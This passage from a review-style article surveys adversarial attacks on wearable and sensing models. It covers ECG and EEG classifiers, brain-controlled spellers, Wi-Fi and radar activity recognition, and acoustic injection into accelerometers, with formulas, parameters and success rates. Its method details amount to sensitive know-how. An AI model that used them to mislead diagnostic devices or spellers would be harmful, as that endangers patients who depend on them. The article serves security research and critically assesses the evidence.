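The attacker's difficulty is that the encoder has no classes, so there is no wrong answer to push it towards. Cong and colleagues solve this by building a makeshift classifier. They run the labelled recordings through the encoder and average the outputs for each class $c$, which gives a typical example or prototype $p_c$. For a new recording $x$ with encoder output $z(x)$, they measure how closely it points in the same direction as each prototype, and turn these similarities into a loss for the true class $y$:

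$$s_c(x)=\cos\big(z(x),p_c\big),\qquad L(x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}}$$

The loss grows as the recording moves away from its own prototype and towards the others. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss through the public encoder and takes one fast gradient sign step.

With few recordings, the prototypes are unreliable, because EEG varies a lot between people and sessions even when the task stays the same. The researchers therefore rescale the encoder's output before they compare anything. They find the directions in which recordings of the same class vary, and divide each direction by the square root of its variance $\lambda_j$, so that a direction full of irrelevant variation doesn't dominate. Since a handful of recordings gives a poor estimate of each variance, they first pull it towards the average $\bar\lambda$:

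$$\tilde\lambda_j=(1-\rho)\lambda_j+\rho\bar\lambda$$

For example, if the variances are 9 and 1, their average is 5, and $\rho=0.5$ gives 7 and 3. The noisier direction still gets less weight, but the correction is milder.

The tests of the attack covered three EEG tasks and four encoders. Some private systems kept the encoder fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, while others continued training the whole encoder. The attack lowered accuracy in both kinds of system, and by more than attacks that push the encoder's output away from its starting point without regard to the task. The attack is untargeted and assumes the attacker can edit the recording on its way to the model.

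This is good evidence that keeping the final model secret doesn't protect a system built on a public encoder, but weaker evidence that sharing an encoder makes attacks transfer better. Testing the second claim would require comparing the attack with an identical one that uses a different encoder of similar quality. Nobody appears to have published either experiment for accelerometer or pulse data.

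In their accelerometer study, Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend training on private data because attacks transfer poorly between distant datasets. But the EEG attack worked even though the developer's data were private. Personalisation might protect less than expected for the same reason if it means adjusting a shared encoder to each user, because some of the original features will survive.

For now, two things limit the danger for wearables. Many of the largest wearable datasets are proprietary, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues note, and an outsider can't compute gradients through a secret encoder. Existing encoders also expect particular sensors at particular time resolutions. An adversarial example made for an encoder that reads raw accelerometer data can't be entered into Apple's model, which takes hourly summaries. Secrecy offers less protection when one company uses the same encoder for a watch's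 activity, sleep and heart-rhythm functions, because a single leak would expose all three.

### Ordinary faults are a separate matter

Training a model on millions of hours of messy data may not make it robust to ordinary faults, although the evidence comes from forecasting rather than health. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 forecasting models data on energy, electricity use and weather, introduced simulated faults, and divided each model's error with faults by its error without them. The three pretrained models had the worst ratios, at 366, 512 and 555. Two older recurrent networks had ratios of about 1.1.

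Two of the four kinds of fault produced those large ratios. In one, the input switched to a new trend with gaps in the data, and in the other, one sensor's failure spread to others. When a sensor briefly spiked, or channels that normally move together fell out of step, the pretrained models' median error rose by 8% at most.

The test partly explains the first of these cases. Zhao and colleagues alter the trend in a model's input history but score its forecast against the original future. This scoring penalizes models that continue the altered trend and favors those that give little weight to recent data. Even a rule that repeats the last value has an average ratio of 106. The recurrent networks were also only mediocre forecasters on clean data. So the benchmark shows that pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness to faults, but the faults were not designed to cause errors in any particular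 model, and none of the data came from a human body.

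## Do attacks work on heart and brain signals?

Because a cardiologist may look at an electrocardiogram (ECG), an attacker may have to fool a person as well as a network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard image attack, does badly at fooling people. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed two clinicians 100 pairs of ECGs, each with an original and a version altered by PGD. On average, the clinicians picked out 95% of the altered ones.

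Like the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) leaves flat steps in the signal. On an ECG, these steps look like a faint square wave on top of the heartbeat, a pattern no heart could produce.

### Smoothing the attack

Han and colleagues kept PGD but no longer let it change the ECG directly. Their attack adjusts a list of numbers $\theta$, one for each reading, and adds only a smoothed copy of that list to the ECG $x$:

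$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=x+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta * K(s_i,\sigma_i)$$

The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights form a bell-shaped Gaussian kernel $K$, which spans $s_i$ readings and adds up to 1. A larger $\sigma_i$ spreads the weights more evenly. The researchers used five kernels, from 5 to 19 readings wide, and averaged the five results. The recordings have 300 readings per second, so the widest kernel covers about 63 milliseconds, which is usually shorter than the main spike of a heartbeat.

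For example, a kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns a jump in $\theta$ from 0 to 10 into a ramp, so the values 0, 0, 10, 10 become 0, 2.5, 7.5, 10. If $\theta$ alternates between 10 and −10, the averages are all zero and the jitter disappears.

The attack then runs PGD on $\theta$:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{0,\varepsilon}\big\{\theta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta L(f(x_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)),y)\big)\big\}$$

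Here $f$ is the network and $y$ the true label. Because the smoothing is inside the loss, the gradient takes it into account, whereas smoothing the result of ordinary PGD afterwards might erase the details that fooled the network. The clipping keeps every value of $\theta$ within $\varepsilon$ of zero, and since a weighted average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, the change to the ECG stays within $\varepsilon$ too. Han and colleagues started from the result of 20 ordinary PGD steps and then took 40 smoothed ones, with $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=10$. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives $\varepsilon$ as 10 microvolts, roughly 1% of the height of the main spike in a typical ECG.

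### How well it worked

Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that labeled single-lead ECGs as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm or noise, with an accuracy of 0.88. They used 8,528 recordings from a 2017 competition, lasting from 9 to about 60 seconds, and ran the attack on the tenth they had held out for testing. They tried to change atrial fibrillation to "normal", since a missed case can lead to a stroke, and accepted any wrong label for the other recordings. The attack changed the label for 74% of the ECGs that the network had classified correctly.

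The clinicians also judged whether the original and attacked ECGs in each of 250 pairs belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. This is much better evidence that the attacks preserved the true label than the motion-sensor studies offer, since researchers in those studies mostly had to assume the label was unchanged.

The smoothed attack was also harder to spot. When the clinicians tried to tell attacked ECGs from originals in another 100 pairs, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary PGD. Han and colleagues call the examples indistinguishable from real ECGs, which slightly overstates the result. The heart-rhythm specialist was right 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so the specialist's score over 100 pairs is unlikely to be luck.

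The attack doesn't depend on exact values either. The researchers took one successful example, made 1,000 copies with a little random noise, and smoothed them again. The network still misclassified all 1,000. It also misclassified hybrids that joined the first part of one copy to the last part of another.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020. Medical Xpress's (2020) account of the published version gives the same 74% and 1.4% (the share of pairs that the clinicians put in different classes), but describes the 74% as normal ECGs that the network mistook for atrial fibrillation. The 74% is a share of all the test ECGs that the network had read correctly, as Wu and colleagues state in their review.

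### A different measure of similarity

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, attacked a 34-layer network trained on the same collection of recordings. They started from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, and replaced the norm with a measure of how unevenly the change $\delta$ varies from one reading to the next:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta)=\operatorname{Var}(\delta_i-\delta_{i-1})$$

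The changes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) have the same size under all the usual norms. Under this measure, the first scores 0 and the second about 3.6, so the attack selects the first. Dynamic time warping can also compare shapes, but it took 12 seconds per step instead of 0.05, and an attack takes hundreds of steps.

The new measure made the changes look more natural. Chen and colleagues showed 57 people without medical training an original ECG and two altered versions. In 81% of comparisons, the majority judged the smooth version closer to the original than the $L_2$ version. But the $L_2$ version already produced the chosen label in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of classes, compared with almost 100% for the smooth version. Three cardiologists gave every altered ECG the same diagnosis as its original, whichever measure the attack had used, and attributed the small irregularities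 to instrument noise.

So an image attack with its usual norm can produce adversarial ECGs, which the network misclassifies even though the true label stays the same. The cardiologists saw only 12 originals and 36 altered versions, and nobody had told them to look for tampering, which may be why they were less suspicious than the clinicians in Han's study.

### Editing a file or disturbing a live recording

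Chen and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One can edit the recorded ECG. This could be a cardiologist who wants to get a false claim past an insurer's software, or a hacker who intercepts data on its way from a wearable patch to the cloud. Such an attacker could substitute another patient's ECG, but heartbeats are distinctive enough that a system could detect the swap by comparing the recording with the patient's earlier ones. A small change to the patient's own ECG leaves the personal pattern mostly intact.

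The other attacker can't reach the file and has to add a signal while the device is recording. This attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, the device will filter the signal, and the heartbeat under attack is not the one used to design the change. Chen and colleagues built the first two problems into the calculation:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[D(\tau(x+h(\delta)),\tau(x))\big]+c\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[-\log P(t\mid\tau(x+h(\delta)))\big]$$

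Here $\tau$ is a random shift in time, $h$ is a filter that removes very slow drift and the hum of mains electricity, $D$ is the distance between the original and altered signals, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The attack averages over many shifts to find a change that works no matter when the recording begins. The idea comes from image research, where attackers average over viewing angles and lighting.

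They designed each change on one ECG and tried it on 100 others of the same class, with 200 random shifts. The changes produced the chosen label at least 97% of the time for every pair of classes. However, they set a minimum size for the changes so they would work on many recordings, and the cardiologists judged only the edited files, so it is less certain that the true label still applied. The changes also lasted the full 30 seconds, and shorter ones had a considerably lower success rate for most pairs of classes.

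All of this took place in software, but *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, 2021) later used hardware to inject adversarial signals into ECG sensor readings.

### Slow changes and fast ones

Smoothing removes the fast part of a change, so these attacks show that slow changes are enough to fool an ECG network. Jia and Liao restricted their attack to frequencies below 15 Hz and looked for a universal perturbation, one that would work on everybody's ECG. They report that 10 microvolts is too small a limit for this because heartbeats vary too much between people. So they allowed 100 microvolts on some leads and 200 on others, which is 10 to 20 times the limit in Han's study.

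The perturbation succeeded on 82% of ECGs with the network they designed it on. It succeeded on 58% with a residual network trained on the same data, 31% with a hybrid with a transformer, and 29% and 35% on two other ECG collections. For comparison, they designed a universal perturbation with an ordinary image method and smoothed it afterwards. It succeeded on 80% with the original network but only 17% with the residual network. It did slightly better than the first perturbation on the hybrid, so smoothing during the calculation doesn't always help an attack transfer.

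It is doubtful whether the results count as adversarial examples. The attack accepted any wrong label, but 90% of its successes were classified as "heart attack", because the perturbation raises the part of the curve after the main spike, which is a classic sign of a heart attack. Jia and Liao intend this to deceive doctors as well. But if a cardiologist would also read the altered ECG as a heart attack, the network has correctly read a forged recording, and the result is little evidence of a weakness specific to neural networks.

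Fast changes also work. Ordinary PGD adds mostly rapid jitter, and Jia and Liao's undefended model withstood it only 4% of the time. Research on images is consistent with this. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested PGD on models that answer questions about pictures and reports that success rates differed by about three percentage points between attacks restricted to low frequencies and those restricted to high frequencies.

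In ECGs, the frequency of an adversarial change may affect whether it reaches the network unnoticed more than whether it fools the network. A filter can remove fast jitter, but it can't remove everything below 15 Hz without distorting the heartbeat signal.

The weakness also affects people who alter ECGs for harmless reasons. *ECGGuard* (2026) describes a method for hiding a watermark in an ECG, and notes that a watermark is itself a small, structured change that could alter a network's diagnosis. The method therefore limits that effect during training, and the paper tests for it separately, particularly on rare arrhythmias, where the risk is greatest.

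### Simpler models for wearables

The networks in these ECG studies are fairly large, and wearables often run simpler models. *Beyond Input Stability* tested a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on 87,906 heartbeats. Without an attack, the forest caught 96.2% of the abnormal beats. That fell to 50.9% under the fast gradient sign method and to 45.3% under an attack built on a substitute model.

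A random forest has no useful gradient, so even the first attack must have used a gradient from another model or an approximation. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that attacking through a substitute works better than attacking directly. Both figures show that a model without gradients can still be attacked, which agrees with the transfer results for motion sensors.

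Attacks on sleep trackers have been studied less. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a Duke University student project, tested three models that infer sleep stages from wrist sensors. It measured performance by F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Under attack, a model that combines decision trees with a recurrent network fell from 0.87 to 0.63, and a support vector machine fell from 0.81 to 0.52. A purely neural model started lowest, at 0.76, but was the most robust overall. All three models tolerated random noise, so general fragility alone does not explain the effect of the attacks. The acceleration signals were the most vulnerable input in every model.

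### Brain signals

A brain-computer interface lets someone control a computer through brain activity, usually recorded by EEG. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) attacked three convolutional networks with the fast gradient sign method. The method requires the true label, but an attacker can't know what the user is thinking, so their only modification was to use the network's prediction instead. The attack substantially reduced accuracy in most cases.

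In a live attack, the change has to be ready before the recording is complete. PATN, the privacy tool for phones, managed this by predicting changes from earlier readings. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, instead used a universal perturbation $v$ that the attacker calculates beforehand:

$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_y(x+v)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v\|_\infty\le 0.2$$

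Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$, averaged over all the training recordings. The researchers again used the network's own answers in place of the correct labels. They tested three tasks: detecting the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare they were waiting for; telling from a person's brain response whether feedback was good or bad; and telling which of four movements a person was imagining. The table shows the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of EEGNet, a small network designed for EEG.

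| Task | Person tested | No attack | Random noise | Universal perturbation | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | In the training data | 79% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| P300 | New | 63% | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| Feedback | In the training data | 73% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Feedback | New | 68% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Imagined movement | In the training data | 61% | 48% | 25% | 25% |
| Imagined movement | New | 44% | 38% | 25% | 25% |

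The attack reduced every score to the level of guessing, because the network gave nearly the same answer whatever the person's brain was doing. Random noise with the same maximum size did much less harm, although its effect on imagined movement was not negligible. In the "new" rows, both the network and the perturbation were made using other people's data, so the attacker needed no recordings of the victim, but still needed the network itself. Those networks were not very accurate even before the attack.

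How well perturbations transferred between networks depended on the task. When Liu and colleagues trained the networks separately for each person, perturbations made on one network cut the others' balanced accuracy on the P300 task to 62% or less. On the feedback task, one network stayed at 65% or 66%, barely below its normal 68%. Adding the same signal to every electrode would be simpler but weakened the attack, which then had no effect on one network that recognised imagined movements.

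The frequencies of the perturbations also varied by network. On the P300 task, the perturbations for two of the networks were mostly low-frequency, between 3 and 8 Hz for EEGNet, while those for the third were spread more widely and reached higher frequencies. The vulnerable frequencies therefore depend on the network's design as well as the signal.

### Putting words in someone's mouth

Some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, can communicate only through a brain-controlled speller. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, attacked two types of speller, neither of which used deep learning.

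A P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in turn. The user looks at one character, and the computer finds the row and column that trigger the strongest P300 brain response. Zhang and colleagues calculated a short signal that makes an ordinary response look like a P300, then added it to the EEG whenever the row or column of the attacker's chosen character flashed. With 15 repetitions of each flash, the speller typed the attacker's character 95% of the time for one volunteer and 91% for the other. The added signal was at most about 9% as strong as the EEG, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

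Success rates varied much more among eight patients with ALS, ranging from 3% to 100% and averaging 55%. For four of them, the speller almost never typed the character they wanted. The attack also required precise timing, and a signal designed for one patient hardly ever worked on another.

That last result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a perturbation can work on a new person. Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but it may be that Liu and colleagues attacked one network shared by everyone, whereas each patient's speller was trained only on that patient's data. If so, the result supports Sah and Ghasemzadeh's untested suggestion that personalised models would be safer.

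In the other type of speller, each of 40 characters flickers at its own rate, between 8 and 15.8 times a second. The brain responds at the same rate as the character the user looks at, and the software identifies that character by comparing the EEG with a set of ideal waves. The attack made the speller select the attacker's chosen character about 80% of the time on average across eight people, using a signal about 5% as strong as the EEG. A signal made for one person usually worked on others too, presumably because the software compares everyone's EEG with the same waves.

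This speller's weakness probably has little in common with that of an image classifier. The speller detects a rhythm, so an attacker can fool it by supplying a false one, as a flickering lamp fooled the pulse readers. A plain wave as strong as the attack, at a rate picked at random from the 40, lowered average accuracy from 87% to 68%, while random noise barely changed it. Wu and colleagues describe a later attack that adds a square wave at the chosen character's rate and succeeds almost every time without using gradients.

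### What researchers had to rebuild

Models for heart and brain signals are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The evidence is stronger than for motion sensors, because clinicians confirmed the labels of altered ECGs and most of the EEG experiments included random noise for comparison. Nearly all of these attacks use the same core method as image attacks, which is to follow the gradient of a loss.

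To adapt image attacks to heart and brain signals, researchers mainly had to redefine which changes to the signal were acceptable. If a cardiologist will see the ECG, the change must be smooth. If the signal is live, the attacker must prepare the change in advance, and it must work despite timing errors. Neither requirement applies to a stored recording that no one will look at, so an attacker can edit it with image methods almost unchanged.

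## Do attacks on Wi-Fi and radar sensing survive physical limits?

Someone who edits a stored ECG can change each reading separately. An attacker outside a Wi-Fi sensing device has less freedom, because the receiver calculates the model's input from radio waves, and the way those waves travel limits which readings can change independently.

### What the model reads

A Wi-Fi channel is made up of dozens of narrow frequencies, and every packet starts with a training signal that both sides know in advance. If the transmitter sends $x_j$ at frequency $j$, the receiver picks up

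$$y_j=h_jx_j+n_j$$

where $n_j$ is noise and $h_j$ describes what the room did to the signal on its way. The receiver divides $y_j$ by the known $x_j$ to estimate $h_j$. These estimates, one per frequency, antenna and packet, are the channel state information (CSI). Receivers need them to decode the data in the packet, and activity recognition is a by-product.

A Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver directly and by bouncing off walls, furniture and people. These paths reinforce each other at some frequencies and partly cancel out at others. When someone moves, the path lengths change and the pattern shifts, and the model learns to recognise these shifts. In a University of Toronto dataset, each sample covers three antennas, 30 frequencies and 250 packets, or 22,500 values, and the model chooses between seven activities, such as falling, sitting down and picking something up. The table of values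 resembles a small picture, so researchers often use image networks to classify it.

Neighbouring values in this table are strongly correlated. Indoor echoes arrive almost together, so nearby frequencies behave alike. Antennas in the same device pick up overlapping sets of echoes, and people move little between packets. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack*, calculate that a 5 GHz channel stays roughly constant for 20 milliseconds when someone moves at 1.5 metres per second. At a thousand packets a second, about 20 readings in a row are nearly identical.

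Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not preserve the ties between a signal's values at neighboring frequencies and moments. It may raise the value at one frequency, lower it at the next, and do the reverse a millisecond later, a pattern that no movement in the room could cause.

### Adding the physics to the attack

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, posted in November 2025 and heavily revised since) measures how much this matters. The revised version tests five neural networks on four public datasets from two families. The networks' two tasks are to recognise what a person is doing and to identify who the person is. The attacker edits the CSI just before it enters the model.

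They ran each attack with and without physical constraints. The constrained version corrects the change $\delta$ after every step:

$$\Pi_{\text{phys}}(\delta)=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\Pi_{\text{antenna}}\big(\Pi_{\text{time}}(\Pi_{\text{frequency}}(\delta))\big)\Big)$$

The innermost correction blends the change at each frequency with those at nearby frequencies. The next averages the changes over neighbouring packets, much as the ECG attacks smoothed theirs, and the third makes the antennas vary together as they do in ordinary CSI. $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then rescales the result to fit the perturbation budget. The table shows average success rates for activity recognition, where any wrong label counted as a success.

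| Attack | First dataset, no constraints | First dataset, constraints | Second dataset, no constraints | Second dataset, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Built on another model | 8.8% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 59.1% | 30.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |

The constraints cut white-box success by about half on one dataset and three quarters on the other, but the attack still worked on at least about a fifth of the inputs. Attacks built on another model rarely worked even without the constraints. With the constraints, they succeeded so rarely that some of the successes may be ordinary errors. In the first version of the study, any misclassification after the attack counts as a success, and the networks misclassified roughly 3% to 7% of unaltered activity samples.

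Oddly, the universal perturbation did better than the white-box attack on the first dataset. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each input could always choose the universal one, so the tailored attack should never do worse with the same budget. In the first version, the universal perturbations had the largest budget, while the white-box averages included smaller budgets. If the revised version does the same, that would explain the result.

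### How firm are these results?

In the first version, physical constraints reduced PGD's success rate from 57% and 48% on two activity datasets to 0.2% on both, and the paper concluded that physical realism almost entirely neutralised the attacks. In the revised version, the white-box success rates under constraints are roughly a hundred times higher. The networks and datasets also changed between versions, so no single cause is certain, but the effect of physical limits evidently depends a lot on how researchers build them into the attack.

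Part of the reason may be that the first version smoothed the change after each of 100 steps, which would have removed most of the fine detail the attack found early on. Han and colleagues avoided this in their ECG attack by including the smoothing in the loss. A CSI attack built that way might well succeed more often than the constrained rates in the table, so those rates aren't an upper limit for physically plausible attacks.

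Success rates also varied widely around the averages. In the first version, white-box success on the Toronto data with the largest budget averaged 62%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. A set of percentages with that average can't have a standard deviation much above 48, so most attacks must have succeeded either nearly always or hardly ever. This is partly because the average combined attacks with and without constraints. The spreads in the revised study are large too, so the averages are a poor guide to how any one network would fare.

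Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also conclude that identification is inherently much harder to attack than activity recognition. But their revised study used untargeted attacks on activity recognition and targeted attacks, which are harder, on identification. The first version allows a fairer comparison because it tried both kinds of attack on both tasks. Untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts, succeeded 57% of the time on identification and 61% and 67% of the time on the two activity datasets. Targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen answer, succeeded 34% of the time on identification and 48% and 57% of the time on the activity datasets. Identification was somewhat harder to attack in both cases, but the gap was small for untargeted attacks. The identification dataset also had 14 classes, at least twice as many as either activity dataset, which may have made a chosen class harder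 to reach.

Their finding about network size is also unsettled. In the revised study, the simplest network resisted attacks best on average, but in the first version, three very small networks were easier to fool than three larger ones. The small networks shared an encoder that compressed the CSI before classification, which may have mattered more than their size. Neither version justifies choosing a network for its size alone.

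Sharing an encoder may make attacks transfer better, a question the EEG attack on public encoders left open. With the largest budget, untargeted attacks transferred 83% of the time between the three small networks, which shared an encoder, and 16% of the time between the three larger networks, which did not. The developers had continued to train each small network, including its encoder, after attaching the classifier, but this didn't remove the shared weakness. The small networks were also more fragile in general, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

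### The limits depend on where the attacker is

The physical constraints describe how a room alters a radio signal. An attacker who edits channel state information (CSI) inside the receiver can ignore them unless software checks that the readings are plausible. Over-the-air experiments have shown that an attacker who controls the transmitter can also violate some of them.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, altered the training signal. The receiver still divides by the original $x_j$, so if the transmitter sends $\alpha x_j$ instead, the receiver's estimate becomes $\alpha h_j$. When they tripled the training signal at one frequency, the measured strength there rose about threefold, from 1.19 to 3.59. A transmitter can therefore change one frequency without changing its neighbours, which the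 frequency constraint of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes would rule out.

Li and colleagues tested two systems, one that recognised six activities and one that identified users, with 35 volunteers in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony. They designed a universal perturbation for each target label and transmitted it while people moved about. The activity recogniser gave the target label 90% of the time on average, compared with 0.6% without the attack. The user-identification system named the target person 84% of the time, compared with 1% without the attack. Random interference could hardly produce the attacker's choice of six activities so reliably, so this is good evidence that a calculated perturbation can still work after travelling through a room.

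However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers calculated the perturbations using the target models and placed the transmitter and receiver two metres apart. The size of the changes is also uncertain. Li and colleagues limited the changes to 5% of the signal's norm, but they also let each frequency fall to half or rise to three times its original strength. If all 52 frequencies were equally strong, halving just one would change the signal by 7%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

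Attacks on the training signal have a natural limit on perturbation size, which sensor data often lack. The receiver uses the same CSI to decode ordinary data, so too large a change corrupts packets and makes the connection slow or unreliable, which users can notice without looking at a CSI plot. Li and colleagues limited their changes for this reason. Whether the connection still works normally is a more useful test of "imperceptible" than any norm on the model's input.

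### An attacker who knows nothing about the target

Kim and colleagues assume less knowledge than Li and colleagues do. In their scenario, a household's router protects privacy by confusing a device that secretly tracks people's movements. The router's owner doesn't know which model the device uses, how long its windows are or when they begin. Their system, GRAW, uses a substitute model to learn which changes disrupt tracking, then predicts each change from the latest CSI. PATN, the phone privacy tool, works similarly.

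In software tests, the GRAW attack reduced the accuracy of all seven activity recognisers tested, including a random forest and a transformer, to chance. In a live test with software-defined (programmable) radios, a change about 63% as strong as the training signal reduced a recogniser's accuracy by more than half, while 99.7% of packets arrived intact. A change 79% as strong reduced accuracy to chance among five activities.

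These success rates are not directly comparable with the others. Kim and colleagues define attack success as the share of the original accuracy that the model loses, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%. They counted any wrong answer towards success, and many of the altered samples in their own dataset were labelled "turn". In the software tests, the attack made one recogniser miss almost every fall but impaired its recognition of running much less.

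A change of 63% is also much larger than the tiny alterations that fooled image classifiers, and larger than the changes allowed in the University College London study. The real gap between the two studies is probably wider, because at least the first version of the London study subtracted each frequency's average before measuring the signal's size. Kim and colleagues instead measured their changes against the full training signal, most of which carries no information about movement.

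Changes this large might do considerable damage even if they were random. Kim and colleagues compared GRAW with five other calculated attacks, some of which did far less harm at the same strength, so the pattern of the change matters as well as its size. A comparison with random changes of equal strength would still have been useful.

The difference in size may explain why GRAW's changes fooled unfamiliar models while attacks in the University College London study rarely transferred. It also makes GRAW's result more relevant to privacy than to stealthy sabotage, because a householder doesn't mind if a spying device's owner notices that something is wrong. The householder might mind if their own fall detector stopped working, though, and Kim and colleagues leave how to avoid disrupting legitimate devices to future work.

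### One signal, several antennas

An attacker at the transmitter does face one limit that an attacker inside the receiver doesn't. A change to the training signal reaches all the receiving antennas at once and multiplies the reading at each by the same factor. Suppose the true values at two antennas are 2 and 1, and the attack calls for raising the first by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5. No single factor can do both. Kim and colleagues choose the factor $1+b$ that comes closest. With $h$ for the true values and $a$ for the desired changes,

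$$b=\frac{h\cdot a}{\|h\|^2}=\frac{2(0.5)+1(-0.5)}{2^2+1^2}=0.1$$

The first value rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, so the second moves in the wrong direction.

In practice this limit weakened the attack only slightly. Kim and colleagues compared GRAW with a hypothetical attacker who could set every antenna's reading separately. That attacker could have halved a recogniser's accuracy with a change less than 20% weaker than GRAW's, and had almost no advantage when the aim was to reduce the recogniser to guessing. Presumably the many frequencies and packets gave GRAW enough other ways to mislead the model.

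The hardware is a more serious obstacle. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker could alter the training signal by replacing a router's software, and they mention popular open-source versions. Kim and colleagues write that ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't allow this, and that even those open-source versions give no access to the training signal. Both teams used software-defined radios, so neither has shown the attack on a household router.

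### Interference from outside, and radar

An attacker who doesn't control the transmitter can try to add a signal from another device. In *IS-WARS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues used signals from other wireless technologies that share spectrum with Wi-Fi, and report that this easily misled many existing recognition systems in real-world experiments. But according to Kim and colleagues, the method was designed for a single antenna and requires the attacker to know the target model, its window length and its sampling rate. An attacker outside the house would rarely know all of this.

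*Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) reports that attacks on the Wi-Fi signal also threaten breathing monitors, the application closest to mobile health. But a false rhythm in the signal might fool even a well-designed monitor, as it might with camera pulse readers. A wrong breathing rate is therefore weak evidence that these monitors share the adversarial vulnerability found in image classifiers.

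Most of the evidence on radar comes from changes to the model's input. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) traces this research to an attack on Doppler sensors, which detect movement from the change in frequency of a reflected wave. In 2023, Xie, Jiang and colleagues reported a universal attack on activity recognition by millimetre-wave radar, which uses much shorter waves than ordinary Wi-Fi. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues class it as a digital attack, meaning the attacker edits the data directly.

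That result shows that radar models share the weakness, but it doesn't show that someone across the room could exploit it. A typical radar sends and receives its own signal, so an attacker has no separate router to take over. They would have to hack the radar itself or aim a second signal at it with the right timing. Kim and colleagues suggest adapting their method to millimetre-wave radar, but they tested it only on Wi-Fi.

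## Can an attacker alter what a real device measures?

Someone who attacks a Wi-Fi sensing system from outside has to get a calculated change through a radio receiver. Attacks on watches, phones and chest straps face a similar obstacle, but most experiments on data from these devices avoid it by changing numbers in a file. Image researchers moved beyond files early, first by photographing printed adversarial examples and later by sticking dots over a camera lens. Other researchers have falsified the readings of real motion and heart sensors, but mostly by feeding the device a convincing signal of something that wasn't happening, rather than by fooling a model with a small change.

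### Four routes

One way to alter a measurement is to change the body or its surroundings and let the sensor record the result, as the flickering lamp did with the pulse readers. Printed patterns work this way against cameras. Motion sensors have no good equivalent of a printed pattern, because shaking the wrist to disturb the reading creates real motion for the sensor to measure.

Sensor injection exploits a physical quirk of the sensor. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on sensor hardware, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that attackers often need to know how a particular sensor responds, but not which model reads its output. Sound has falsified motion sensors' readings from at most about eight metres away, typically with an amplifier that makes the equipment hard to carry. Xiao and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack, which can make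 it look more practical than it is.

Data-path attacks require access to the device or its connections. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A survey on security and privacy issues in wearable health monitoring devices*, list communication, authentication and data integrity as the main security challenges for wearables. For heart monitors, *Beyond Input Stability* also lists compromised firmware (the device's built-in software) and tampering in the supply chain as ways to gain that access.

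Finally, the wearer may be the attacker. A wearer who cheats has unlimited time with the device and doesn't need to break into anything. They may not need any technology, since they can shake a fitness band by hand or lend it to a more active friend.

### Sound that counts as steps

In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used sound to falsify accelerometer readings. These chips contain a tiny mass on springs and calculate acceleration from how far the mass moves. Sound also pushes on the mass, and at the right pitch each wave adds to the movement caused by the last. A chip should remove such fast vibrations before reporting a reading, but many of the chips tested did this badly.

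The researchers tested 20 models from five manufacturers. In 15 of them, some of the vibration leaked through the chip's filter, which let an attacker steer the reading for anywhere from a second or two to about 30 seconds. In 13 models, the vibration overloaded the amplifier and produced a steady false reading, which the attacker could shape for as long as they liked. To demonstrate this, the researchers made motionless chips output readings that spelled "WALNUT" when graphed. Two chips of the same model behaved identically, so an attacker could practise on their own chip.

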